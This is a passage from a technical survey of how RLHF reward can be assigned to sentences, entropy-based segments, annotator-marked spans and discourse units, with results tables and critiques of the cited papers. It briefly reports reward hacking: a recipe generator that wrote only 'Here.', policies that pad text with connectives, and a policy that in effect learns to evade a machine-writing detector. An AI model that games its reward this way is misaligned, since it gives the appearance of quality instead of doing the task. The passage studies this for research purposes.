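The response scores 0.33 in total, and the bad advice in the middle gets a negative reward. ABC could not give it one in a response with a positive score. Training then credits each token with the sum of the rewards for its own sentence and all later ones. Before the drift penalty, tokens in the three sentences get 0.33, 0.21 and 0.30. The bad sentence gets the least credit, but its tokens' credit is still positive because it includes the reward for the good sentence that follows.

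On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, this model beat a response-level model trained on the same data by 2.7% on average. Its lead was largest in the reasoning category, at more than 4%. Qiu and colleagues then used it to train a small Llama model and compared that model with several alternatives on AlpacaEval. The table shows how often their model won. The second column adjusts for length because AI judges tend to favour longer answers.

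| Opponent | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 79.1 | 62.0 |
| Trained with a response-level reward model | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Trained with a token-level reward model | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Response-level reward model, used to score sentences | 76.5 | 59.5 |
| Sentence-level reward model, used to score whole responses | 55.8 | 53.4 |

Nearly all of the advantage over ordinary response-level training disappears once length is controlled. With 805 prompts, a result of 51.4% is within sampling error of a tie. The last row is the cleanest test of where to put the reward, since both versions use the same reward model and give each response the same total reward. The sentence-by-sentence version does slightly better.

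In the fourth row, a reward model trained only on finished responses is used to score unfinished ones. Judging by results against the same opponent, it did far worse than the purpose-built model and also worse than leaving the reward at the end.

Two further tests show that the results depend on how sentences are scored and how the text is segmented. When Qiu and colleagues scored sentences directly, without taking differences, and averaged the scores, the sentence-level model did worse than the response-level one on AlpacaEval (40.1% against 44.0%). The smallest version of the segmenter gave the worst results, but replacing the medium version with the largest improved the win rate by only 0.06%, while training took 19.7% longer.

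### Cutting text where the next token is hard to predict

A sentence can be too long to locate a fault precisely. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, look for smaller units that still hold together. They assume that a language model finds the next token easy to predict in the middle of a phrase and hard to predict where a new one begins. Before each token $y_i$ they compute the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

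$$H_i = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i})\,\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If $H_i$ is above 1.75, token $y_i$ starts a new segment. With natural logarithms, that cutoff is the entropy of a choice among about six equally likely tokens. After "Mara stopped taking the", a model given a question about tablets would assign a high probability to one next word. After "on Wednesday," the sentence could continue in many ways, so a boundary is likely there. The predictions come from the model before reinforcement learning, and a different model might cut the same text elsewhere.

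The reward model gives each of the $T$ segments a score, and the average of these scores has to match the human preferences:

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

In Yin and colleagues' method, annotations apply to whole responses, but the reward model scores segments. They also describe the segment as the action, but they divide each segment's reward evenly among its tokens and pass the result to a standard PPO program, which updates the policy token by token.

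The reward model learns from an average of segment scores, but PPO maximizes their sum, so a policy could raise its total by writing more segments that score above zero. Normalizing the scores limits this. For each relative position $p$ in a response (the fraction of its segments reached so far), the researchers estimate the typical reward and its spread as linear functions of $\log p$, then subtract the typical reward from each segment's score and divide by the spread. A typical segment then contributes about zero wherever it appears.

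The main comparison used Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, trained with four unit sizes. AI judges scored the results on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries.

| Scored unit | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Answer length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.9 | 14.4 | 1,473 | 25.1 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 29.1 | 2,164 | 31.3 |
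| "Sentence" | 25.6 | 32.9 | 2,626 | 32.8 |
| Token | 27.8 | 26.5 | 1,940 | 27.2 |
| Entropy-based segment | 31.1 | 34.5 | 2,257 | 34.0 |

Segment-level reward scored highest on every quality measure here, and did so again with two other starting models. On the length-controlled measure, it beat whole-response reward by 6.8 points with Phi-3.1-mini and 3.9 points with Llama-3-8B. With Llama, though, it beat token-level reward by only 1.3 points.

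The table puts "sentences" in quotation marks because Yin and colleagues split text at commas, colons and line breaks as well as full stops, so many of the pieces were much smaller than sentences. They also averaged direct scores, a method that failed in Qiu and colleagues' own tests. Together, the experiments suggest that averaging direct scores works poorly with punctuation-based units, but they leave open how well sentences do with a better method.

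Swapping the reward models produced a pattern similar to that in the sentence experiments. Scoring segments with an ordinary response-level model reduced the length-controlled win rate to 14.4%, below that of the untrained policy. Scoring whole responses with the segment-level model gave 27.2%, almost the same as with an ordinary model. So in this experiment the gain came from using segment scores within the response, not from the reward model scoring whole responses better.

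That gain was fragile. With no normalization, the length-controlled win rate fell from 31.1% to 19.6%, and two simpler kinds of normalization gave 17.3% and 20.3%. All three are well below the 27.1% for plain whole-response reward. The way of spreading a segment's reward over its tokens mattered as well:

| Reward within a segment | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Answer length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) |
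|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 26.0 | 2,666 | 39.1 |
| Repeated in full on every token | 26.3 | 1,795 | 23.0 |
| Divided evenly | 31.1 | 2,257 | 34.0 |

Repeating a segment's reward on every token multiplies the penalty for a long bad segment, which led the policy to write much shorter answers. Putting the whole reward on one token produced the longest answers and the best Arena-Hard score, so dividing the reward evenly among the tokens was not best on every measure.

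The right segment size is also uncertain. Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 worked better than 1.5, which produces shorter segments. Yin and colleagues report that segments at the better cutoffs average 10 to 22 tokens, "or about 3 to 7 words". English words seldom take three tokens each, so one of these figures is probably wrong. Segments of 3 to 7 words would be phrases, while many segments of 10 to 22 tokens would be as long as clauses or short sentences.

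### Dividing a fixed score among sentences, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that assigning credit to smaller units of text can make training worse. People judge whole responses, the reward model imitates their judgements imperfectly, and dividing its score among parts of a response amplifies the noise. *S2T-RLHF* therefore divides the score among sentences first and allows only limited adjustment within each sentence.

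Dividing a response's score into fixed shares leaves its relative error unchanged. If the score has an error of 10%, a sentence given a quarter of it also has an error of 10%. Estimating the shares adds noise, and a finer division has more shares to estimate, each from a smaller change in the reward model's output. The argument that finer credit is noisier therefore applies to methods that estimate token credit from a noisy model, but not to an even split.

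The method keeps an ordinary reward model and works in two stages. In the first, it deletes one word at a time from a sentence, in up to three versions, and records how the response's score and the sentence's embedding change. A regression summarizes these changes as a vector $v_i$, the direction in which changes to the sentence's meaning affect the score most. The sentences then "bargain" over the reward $R$. With $M_{ij}$ the dot product of $v_i$ and $v_j$, the method looks for positive numbers $\beta_i$ that satisfy

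$$u_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\,\beta_j, \qquad u_i\,\beta_i = 1$$

and gives sentence $i$ the reward $R\,u_i / \sum_j u_j$.

If two sentences have vectors at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1, then $\beta$ is 1/3 and 1, $u$ is 3 and 1, and the sentences get 75% and 25% of the reward. Reversing either vector would not change these shares, so here a sentence whose wording lowers the score gets as large a share of a positive reward as one whose wording raises it by the same amount. The method finds sentences that affect the score, which are not necessarily good ones.

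In the second stage, a small network trained alongside the policy divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Multiplying the two shares gives each token a weight $w_t$, which adjusts the response's ordinary advantage $A$:

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight, $\lambda$ (between 0 and 1) sets how much the weights count, and clipping keeps them within limits. No token's advantage can have the opposite sign to the response's, and an error in $A$ affects every token that gets credit. This weakens Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument that the method breaks up the shared signal.

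Gemma-2-9B was trained three times with each version of the method, and each run was measured for how much the training objective jumped between steps and how far the policy drifted from its starting point. The "tokens only" version isn't purely token-level, because it gives every sentence an equal share of the credit and varies the credit only within sentences.

| How the credit varies | Objective jumps, first 1,000 steps | Objective jumps, steps 5,000–6,000 | Drift, steps 5,000–6,000 |
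|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ordinary RLHF) | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| Sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 |

The full method had the steadiest objective in both periods, but its advantage fell from about elevenfold in the first to 35% in the later one, and the reported spreads are larger than the differences between methods. Ordinary RLHF drifted least in the later period and had the least variable reward scores throughout, so whether the full method is more stable overall depends on the measure.

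A stress test supports the noise argument more directly. At about three times the usual learning rate, the rewards under two token-level methods, ABC and SCAR, fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while the reward under the full method did not collapse. But this was a single illustrative run, and the methods differ in more than the size of their units.

Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and a reward model larger than the one used in training, then compared the full method's answers with those of its parts.

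| Opponent of the full method | GPT-4o-mini: wins / losses (%) | Reward model: wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.0 / 36.5 | 51.1 / 39.5 |
| Sentences only | 54.5 / 35.4 | 49.5 / 44.6 |
| Tokens only | 48.6 / 41.6 | 52.2 / 43.5 |

The combination won every comparison. If sentences were the right level for credit, the sentences-only version should have been the stronger competitor, but it was only when the reward model was the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, it did no better against the full method than ordinary RLHF did. The bargaining stage also had little effect on preferences. Giving all sentences equal shares lowered the win rate against ordinary RLHF only from 53.3% to 51.4%. Almost all of the method's extra computation goes into estimating those shares. Each training step took 81.5% longer than in ordinary RLHF, mostly because the reward model had to score many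 altered responses.

### Letting annotators choose the span

These three newer methods infer local credit from judgements of whole responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to highlight spans of any length that they liked or disliked, and to tick reasons. The Llama model that had written the response then rewrote it one disliked span at a time, from left to right. A response with five disliked spans produced a chain of six responses, each meant to be better than the last.

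They trained on these chains with direct alignment, which adjusts the policy using pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Annotators marked free spans, but the training compared whole responses that differed mainly in one place. They tried several ways of making the pairs and rated the resulting models by Elo score, where a higher number means more expected wins.

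| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites only, as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two sampled responses, ranked by annotators | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each step and the next, sampled down | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
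| Each step and the next, all pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The full step-by-step method scored 169 points higher than ordinary ranking, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The confidence interval for this gap only just excludes zero with human judges, but the gap was larger with the AI judge. Step-by-step pairs did not differ significantly from a single complete rewrite, so training on many small, localized changes added little, if anything, over making all the changes at once.

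The comparison with ranking changes several things at once. The rewriting model was given the reasons for each complaint and the source document, and its edits produced better text than either sampled response. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test a model that rewrote its answers without human highlights, or one that used feedback tied to sentences. Their results support detailed criticism followed by revision, but they don't show that free spans are better units than sentences.

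The highlights show how much text people mark when nobody sets the unit. The annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in 1,448 spans, an average of nearly 80 words each. A few very long highlights may have raised that average, but it is several times the length of a normal sentence. Annotators agreed moderately about which response was better but hardly at all about exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues treat the disagreement about spans as useful variety, since nobody asked the annotators to mark every fault and one person might well endorse another's highlights. Marking the spans added only 9% to the time needed to rank two responses.

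Fixing one span at a time can also create new faults. Suppose an assistant tells Mara to stop taking her tablets because the rash is an allergic reaction, and an annotator dislikes both the advice and the reason. The first edit changes the advice to "keep taking them" but leaves the reason unchanged. The new version contradicts itself, yet it counts as an improvement in training. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate versions may be worse than the originals for this reason.

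### Where sentences fail as units

Punctuation is an unreliable guide to sentence boundaries because a dot can also mark a decimal or a function call. Qiu and colleagues therefore abandoned punctuation rules and used a trained segmenter. In code, even perfect boundaries might not help, since whether a line is correct can depend on a definition fifty lines away. Chen and colleagues suggest checking individual steps or running a verifier for proofs and programs, and CH-Wang and colleagues doubt that feedback on code should be attached to stretches of text at all.

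Lists raise a different problem. Suppose a reply to Mara reads "See a doctor if you notice:" followed by "swelling", "fever" and "trouble breathing" on separate lines. A splitter that cuts at colons and line breaks produces four fragments, none of which is a complete claim. A splitter that cuts only at full stops may treat the whole list as one unit, so one wrong item lowers the score of the others. In dialogue, a complete sentence may be just "No", and whether that is good advice depends on the question.

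The reward models discussed here reduce this last problem because they process each segment in context. The question-answering models of Wu and colleagues also process the text that follows it. Such a model could in principle give "Her rash was gone by Friday" a lower score when it comes right after "Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday", if its training labels or preferences penalized similar pairs.

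Many sentences also contain more than one claim. If a reward model penalized "Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday, so her rash was gone by Friday" for its false causal claim, the penalty would also discourage stating the two true events. Wu and colleagues' sub-sentence rule would separate the events, but only because there is a comma before "so". Without the comma, the rule would leave the sentence whole. The rule would also split "The rash was red, itchy and sore" after "red".

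## The case for clause-sized discourse units and the relations between them

Elementary discourse units (EDUs) avoid both mistakes of the comma rule. The list of the rash's symptoms has one verb and is a single EDU. The sentence about stopping the tablets has two coordinated clauses, and Carlson and Marcu's rules divide it before "so" whether or not the writer used a comma.

One argument for scoring EDUs is that they have better boundaries. Another is that discourse analysts record how much each unit matters and how it connects to the rest of the text, and a reward model could use both kinds of information.

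### One clause, roughly one claim

An elementary discourse unit (EDU) usually contains about one statement, which a judge can label true or false, so a reward model could penalize a false clause without penalizing the clauses around it.

Many factual errors occur in sentences with several clauses. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, ran an automatic RST parser on machine-written summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Annotators had already checked 3,138 of the summary sentences for factual errors. Of the sentences with no error, 23% consisted of a single EDU, compared with 10% of those that got a person or thing wrong and 8% of those that got circumstances such as time or place wrong. These figures are not adjusted for sentence length, and longer sentences have more room for mistakes. But among sentences with errors in how statements are linked, the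 kind closest to the one about Mara's rash, 23% consisted of a single EDU, the same share as among correct sentences.

Some EDUs aren't complete statements. In "Stop taking the tablets if your throat swells", the condition is a separate EDU. The full sentence is sensible, but the advice alone could lead someone to give up a medicine they need, and the condition alone is neither true nor false. Verbs of speech cause a similar problem. "Some websites claim the tablets cause every rash" may be an accurate report, even though its second EDU, "the tablets cause every rash", is false. A model that scored each EDU in isolation would do worse on these examples than one that scored sentences. Scoring EDUs therefore makes sense only if the reward model also uses the relations between them.

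### How much each clause matters

A plain average over EDUs would count an aside as heavily as the main advice. RST suggests a remedy, since a relation with a nucleus and a satellite ranks one above the other. Huber, Xiao and Carenini (2021), in *W-RST*, give the two branches at each node of the tree weights that sum to 1, then combine the branches from the bottom up:

$$c_p = w_l\,c_l + w_r\,c_r$$

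Here $c_l$ and $c_r$ represent the left and right branches, and $c_p$ represents the larger span they form. Huber and colleagues used this formula to combine word embeddings, but it also works for scores. An EDU's weight in the whole text is the product of the weights on the path from the root to that EDU.

Suppose an assistant tells Mara, "You can keep taking the tablets, because the rash isn't an allergy, as your blood test showed," but she never had a blood test. The advice is the nucleus, and the other two clauses together are its satellite. Within that satellite, the claim about the rash is the nucleus and the claim about the test is the satellite. If every nucleus gets 0.7 and every satellite 0.3, the three clauses have weights of 0.7, 0.21 and 0.09. If the first two clauses score 1 and the invented test scores 0, the response scores 0.91. The weights reflect what the writer was trying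 to convey, but they limit the penalty for a fabricated medical result to 0.09.

The summary data suggest that this is a common problem. Zhong and Litman found that sentences with factual errors were significantly less central in the RST tree than correct ones. Their metric, which checks summaries against source documents and plays no part in training, therefore treats peripheral sentences more strictly. If a sentence has a factual-support score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and a centrality $x_i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average centrality in the summary, the adjusted score is

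$$f(s_i) = s_i^{\,1 + (\bar{x} - x_i)}$$

If the average centrality is 0.5, a sentence that scores 0.8 drops to about 0.75 if its own centrality is 0.2 and rises to about 0.86 if it is 0.8. A second adjustment lowers the scores of sentences whose elementary discourse units (EDUs) form deeper trees.

Together, the adjustments helped a little. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, one fact-checking model improved from 83.2 to 84.8 on government reports and from 78.7 to 79.4 on scientific papers. Its results on news summaries of one to three sentences hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the adjustment for tree depth, so knowing how many clauses a sentence contained helped more than knowing how central it was.

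Huber and colleagues call nuclearity arguably the weakest aspect of RST, because it records which branch matters more but not by how much. Annotators apply it fairly consistently once they have drawn the same tree. Two linguists chose the same label for 1,139 of 1,354 matching subtrees. Huber and colleagues replaced the labels with graded weights taken from neural networks trained on other tasks. Graded weights predicted the ratings of Yelp reviews with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 53.8% to 55.3% for plain nuclearity, depending on how far apart two weights had to be before one branch counted as the nucleus. The graded weights removed the need to tune that cutoff, but they didn't beat plain nuclearity at its best cutoff.

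### What a list of segments leaves out

Tokens, sentences and entropy-based segments are all stretches of text, but the relation between two stretches appears in the text only when a word such as "so" states it. Therefore, no other choice of unit can replace the relations in the discourse approach.

*Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes two passages about vitamin D and flu. One reports a 12% lower incidence with vitamin D, and the other reports no significant overall effect. Both findings are correct, but the first applies only under certain conditions, such as among deficient adults in winter. A model that reads the passages as "a bag of facts", in the paper's phrase, may lose the condition that reconciles them and wrongly conclude that vitamin D protects everyone.

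An RST tree also keeps the number of links manageable. A response with 30 EDUs has 435 possible pairs, too many for a person to check, but a binary tree over it has only 29 relations. Some of these connect larger spans, such as a claim and the paragraph that supports it.

Two experiments tested whether explicit relations help a language model, although neither used them as a reward. In the first, Liu and colleagues had a language model build an RST tree for each retrieved passage, a graph of relations between passages, and a plan for the answer, then gave all three to the model that wrote the answer. With Llama-3.3-70B, this raised an AI judge's score from 62.8 to 71.0 on the shortest inputs and from 35.6 to 54.6 on the longest, compared with supplying only the passages. Across all lengths, the full system scored 62.1, against 56.2 without the trees, 57.1 without the graph and 59.8 without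 the plan. Liu and colleagues ran each setting once.

The second experiment is closer to reward modelling because it used a language model as a judge. Liu and Strube (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to grade the coherence of emails, forum posts and reviews as low, medium or high. Some prompts also listed the PDTB relations between neighbouring sentences. Adding this list raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.5% without fine-tuning, but only from 59.0% to 60.5% after fine-tuning on graded texts. Liu and Strube suspect that fine-tuning teaches the model to pick up some relations from the text. If so, explicit relations may add less to a reward model than the argument for them suggests, since reward models are also fine-tuned on judgements.

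### Rewarding sentence order in recipes

Researchers began rewarding discourse structure well before RLHF became standard for language models. In *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to write recipes. They used the order of sentences as a rough substitute for discourse structure, without EDUs or labelled relations.

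A separate "teacher" network processed human recipes forwards and backwards and learned to represent the two orders as differently as possible. The reward for a generated recipe was its similarity to the human recipe in the correct order, minus its similarity to the human recipe reversed. In one version, every token received the reward for the whole recipe. In the other, the teacher compared windows of several sentences, and each token received only the reward for its own sentence.

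The sentence-level version matched the human recipes better. It scored 5.60 on a measure of overlap in sequences of four cooking actions, compared with 4.44 for the whole-recipe version and 4.83 for a generator trained only to imitate human recipes. The two teachers had also learned from different lengths of text, so the improvement can't be attributed only to where the reward was placed.

Human judges comparing the order of actions in recipes preferred a generator trained with both the sentence-level reward and a word-overlap reward to the imitation-only generator, by 45.3% to 37.7%. They were almost evenly split between the combined-reward generator (40.3%) and one rewarded only for word overlap (41.0%).

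The order reward was also easy to exploit. A generator trained on reward alone wrote only "Here." when asked for a recipe for chili grits. Bosselut and colleagues prevented this by continuing to train the generator on human recipes alongside the reward.

### *Align to Structure*: rewarding human-like discourse trees

Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Align to Structure*, brought RST trees into the reward itself. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to write essays. The reward takes four steps:

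1. A program divides the essay at paragraph level into separate windows of about 400 to 512 tokens, to fit the input limit of the RST parser. The parser builds a tree for each window.
2. Another program looks for discourse motifs, which are small patterns of relations that recur across many texts. It counts each motif and pools the counts from all the windows.
3. A classifier trained to distinguish human from machine writing reads the essay and its motif counts. Its score for human authorship becomes the reward at the final token.
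4. Tokens in motifs that are especially typical of human writing receive an extra reward of $1/(2 \times \text{number of tokens})$.

The windows limit what the first step can find. If a claim on the first page depends on evidence on the third, no tree contains that relation. The pooled counts describe the essay's general style of organization, but they don't record whether its distant parts fit together.

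The illustration of the fourth step counts the tokens within each motif. A Circumstance pattern covering three positions gives each of them 1/6, and a Cause pattern covering two gives each 1/4, so each motif adds 0.5 whatever its length. The classifier's reward in the same illustration is 0.85, so two motifs add more than the classifier does. Unlike RED and ABC, which divide up a fixed score, this bonus increases the total. It can therefore change which essay scores highest, and it rewards the policy for producing more of the favoured patterns.

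The method relies on EDUs but does not score any EDU for what it states. The labels classify whole texts as human or machine writing. The method scores the whole essay and the motifs, and applies updates at the token level.

Kim and colleagues also trained a version with no discourse parser. A model with 72 billion parameters rated each essay from 0 to 5 for logical flow, organization and balance, and the average rating was the reward. A third version used an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences.

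GPT-4o then compared 700-token essays written for 1,000 test prompts. Kim and colleagues report that both kinds of structural training beat the baselines and the parser-based reward improved results most. The winner's share ranged from 51% to 67% across the comparisons, so some were close to ties. Training with one structural reward and then the other added only a marginal gain.

They also tested the models on GovReport, a collection of long US government reports with expert summaries. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated summary shares with the expert one, ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share.

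| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.21 | 20.13 | 50.39 |
| Ordinary reward model | 53.25 | 20.25 | 50.47 |
| Ratings by a language model, no parser | 55.45 | 21.43 | 52.30 |
| Parser-based reward | 55.86 | 21.72 | 52.81 |

The parser-based reward raised ROUGE-1 by 2.65 points. The version without a parser raised it by 2.24, about 85% as much, without using EDUs, trees or labelled relations. Kim and colleagues didn't compare models trained with and without the extra reward for motifs, so it may have contributed nothing.

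Training changed how the model organized its essays. The proportion of motifs typical of human writing rose for about 50 batches and then levelled off, while it slowly declined under standard training. This is good evidence that PPO can alter discourse structure, though rewarding certain patterns should make them more common. The parser-based scores had little or no correlation with the language model's ratings. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two rewards complement each other, but the weak correlation also means that a high score on one measure of structure is a poor predictor of the other.

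Neither reward measures whether an essay is true or harmless. One sample essay from the trained models calls John Stuart Mill "one of the most prominent proponents of relativism", but Mill argued for a single moral standard, the promotion of happiness. A persuasive piece of medical misinformation could also get a high reward if its discourse tree resembled a human author's. The reward comes from a classifier that detects machine writing, so the policy is in effect learning to evade that classifier.

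The same problem applies to individual relations. Suppose the Cause pattern in version A of Mara's story counted as typical of human writing. Its 16 tokens would each receive 1/32, for a total bonus of 0.5. The bonus would be the same if the tablets really had caused the rash, because a motif contains the labels of relations, not the facts they connect.

Kim and colleagues chose EDUs over sentences to get finer detail, but they did not test that choice. No direct comparison of EDU rewards with sentence rewards has turned up elsewhere. The case for scoring clause-sized units therefore rests on an argument from linguistics, with indirect support from experiments on other tasks.

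### A reward with a term for each relation

A more direct use of discourse theory would score the content of each EDU and then score the relations separately. One simple form, offered here as an illustration, is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u(e_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(a,b)\in\mathcal{T}} \sum_{\rho} P(\rho \mid a,b)\; s(a,b,\rho)$$

The first part is a weighted sum of the EDU scores $u(e_i)$, with weights $w_i$ that are based on nuclearity and sum to 1. The second part covers every pair of connected spans $(a,b)$ in the discourse tree $\mathcal{T}$. For each possible relation $\rho$, such as cause or succession in time, $P$ is the probability that the text connects the spans that way, and $s$ is the score for doing so. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much relations count. Both $u$ and $s$ can depend on the prompt and other evidence. Other formulas could combine the same quantities, but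 this one is enough to distinguish the two versions of Mara's story.

The table below uses invented numbers. In this example, the prompt says the rash had been fading since Monday, before Mara stopped taking the tablets. Every EDU in the table is true and scores 1, so the first part of the reward is 1 for every text, whatever the nuclearity weights. We set $\lambda$ to 1 and score a false causal relation −1 and an acceptable relation 0. Version A states the cause with "so", which makes the probability of a causal reading 1. Version B puts the two events in separate sentences, and we set its probability to 0.7. The last row adds an accurate alternative.

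| Text | EDU part | Relation part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday, so her rash was gone by Friday." | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| B: "Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday. Her rash was gone by Friday." | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| C: "Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday, but her rash had been fading since Monday." | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The EDU part alone would give all three texts the same score. The relation part ranks the accurate text first, the misleading suggestion second and the explicit falsehood last. It also penalizes the false link in version A without lowering the score of either true event.

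Version B's score depends heavily on how the parser handles uncertainty. If the parser had to output a single label, B would score 0.0 for a causal reading and 1.0 for mere succession, so parsing errors could easily outweigh the benefit of the extra term. The relation scorer also needs the fact about Monday.

The relation score also needs a position in the text. PPO could assign it to the final token of the second EDU, since the relation doesn't exist until both EDUs are written. Earlier tokens, including "so", would still receive some of the credit or blame.

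The most serious risk is that developers would train the relation scorer on coherence, which is easier to measure than whether a relation is justified. Suppose $s$ were 0.2 for any relation with a clear connective and 0 otherwise. Versions A and C would each score 1.2 and B would score 1.0, which means a false "so" would earn the same reward as an accurate "but".

Policies respond to incentives of this kind. When Kim and colleagues trained on the language model's ratings of structure, the essays used more section headings and more connectives such as "therefore" and "moreover". *RLDE* (2026), which describes a system that trains a model to edit essays, keeps coherence measures out of the reward because a policy rewarded for similarity between neighbouring sentences could insert redundant connectives or repeat key words. An added connective can also change the meaning, as in Mara's case, where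 joining version B's two sentences with "so" turns a misleading suggestion into a false claim.

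## Do people and parsers agree on where units begin and how they relate?

A reward with a term for each relation depends on a discourse parser to find the clauses and label the relations between them. Parsers learn from texts that trained annotators have analysed by hand. Where two annotators would divide or label a text differently, a parser has no single right answer to learn, so its output and any reward based on it would depend on whose analysis it learned from.

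### Measuring agreement on boundaries

Suppose a text has 100 places where a new unit could begin. Two annotators mark 10 places each, and 8 of their marks match. Each annotator marked 2 places that the other did not, and neither marked the remaining 88.

Percentage agreement is the share of places where two people made the same choice. If they both marked the same 8 of 100 places and both left 88 unmarked, their agreement is (8 + 88)/100, or 96%. Most of that comes from the places neither person marked. Two people who each marked 10 places at random would agree on about 82% of the places.

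Boundary F1 ignores the empty places. It takes one annotator's marks as the reference and combines precision $P$, the share of the other annotator's marks that match the reference, with recall $R$, the share of reference marks that the other annotator found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ and $R$ are both 0.8, so F1 is 0.80. Researchers score automatic segmenters the same way, against a human analysis, and usually multiply the result by 100.

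Cohen's kappa corrects percentage agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.96 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.78$$

The expected agreement is 0.82 because two random annotators would both mark a given place with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both skip it with probability 0.9 × 0.9. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

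Kappa depends on what counts as a possible boundary. da Cunha, SanJuan and colleagues (2017), in *Extending Automatic Discourse Segmentation for Texts in Spanish to Catalan*, had two linguists independently divide 20 abstracts from a sports medicine journal. They agreed on 264 boundaries and disagreed on 23. Kappa was 0.96 when every word was a possible boundary but 0.87 when only clauses were. da Cunha and colleagues also report 92% agreement (264 of 287), a much stricter measure than the 96% in the example above because it leaves out places where neither annotator marked a boundary. Counting all 4,676 words as possible boundaries would have given more than 99%.

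All three measures count a boundary that is one word off as a complete error. Two others, WindowDiff and boundary similarity, give partial credit for near misses. WindowDiff slides a window along the text and reports how often the two annotators have different numbers of boundaries inside it, so a lower score means closer agreement. Boundary similarity pairs boundaries that are close together and counts each pair as a partial match.

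Suppose that, in the example, each of one annotator's two leftover marks is one place away from one of the other's. With a window five places wide, about half the length of an average unit, each near miss makes the annotators' counts differ in 2 of the 96 windows, so WindowDiff is about 0.04. If the four leftover marks were far apart, each would make the counts differ in 5 windows, and WindowDiff would be about 0.21. Boundary similarity would be 0.90 for the near misses, if each counts as half a match, and 0.67 for the distant marks.

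Partial credit for a boundary that is one word off makes sense when annotators disagree about whether "so" ends one clause or starts the next, but less so for "Mara stopped the tablets, not because of the rash". Moving the boundary past "not" would leave a second unit that gives the rash as her reason. The studies of clause boundaries discussed here use kappa, F1 or percentages, so they count every near miss as an error.

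### Trained people mostly agree on boundaries

The standard corpus for work on RST is Carlson and Marcu's collection of newspaper articles, the RST Discourse Treebank (RST-DT). *From News to Medical* (Ferracane, Page and colleagues, 2019) reports that RST-DT's annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 on unit boundaries, and tests whether the same rules work on medical writing.

Two linguistics students practised on the news articles, then divided two clinical trial reports into units. Their average kappa over the reports' 11 sections was 0.90. The table shows kappa by section, along with the F1 of the best automatic segmenter tested.

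| Section | Kappa, two annotators | F1, segmenter trained on news |
|---|---|---|
| Summary (35 words and punctuation marks) | 1.00 | 100 |
| Introduction | 0.96 | 86.6 |
| Results | 0.93 | 91.7 |
| Abstract | 0.89 | 95.1 |
| Methods | 0.86 | 93.0 |
| Discussion | 0.84 | 89.0 |

Average agreement was lowest in the discussion sections, which also contain the kind of argument a reward model would most need to follow. The lowest single figure, however, was 0.73, from a methods section full of coordinated and relative clauses. Ferracane and colleagues chose short reports to make the work easier and warn that this may have inflated the agreement. One of the students had also divided all of the texts once before.

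In SciDTB, a corpus of 798 abstracts from computational linguistics papers, a second annotator revised only 28 of 2,772 units, or about 1% (Yang and Li, 2018). Two people working separately would probably have differed more often, because the second annotator was reviewing divisions that a program had made and another annotator had corrected. People tend to leave a plausible boundary alone when they see it already in place.

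The annotators who reached these high kappas all had linguistic training and a detailed manual, and some had months of practice. Ordinary preference annotators, like the crowdworkers who marked error spans for Wu and colleagues, would probably agree less. In practice, a program could divide the text before the annotators saw it.

### Agreement falls when people build trees

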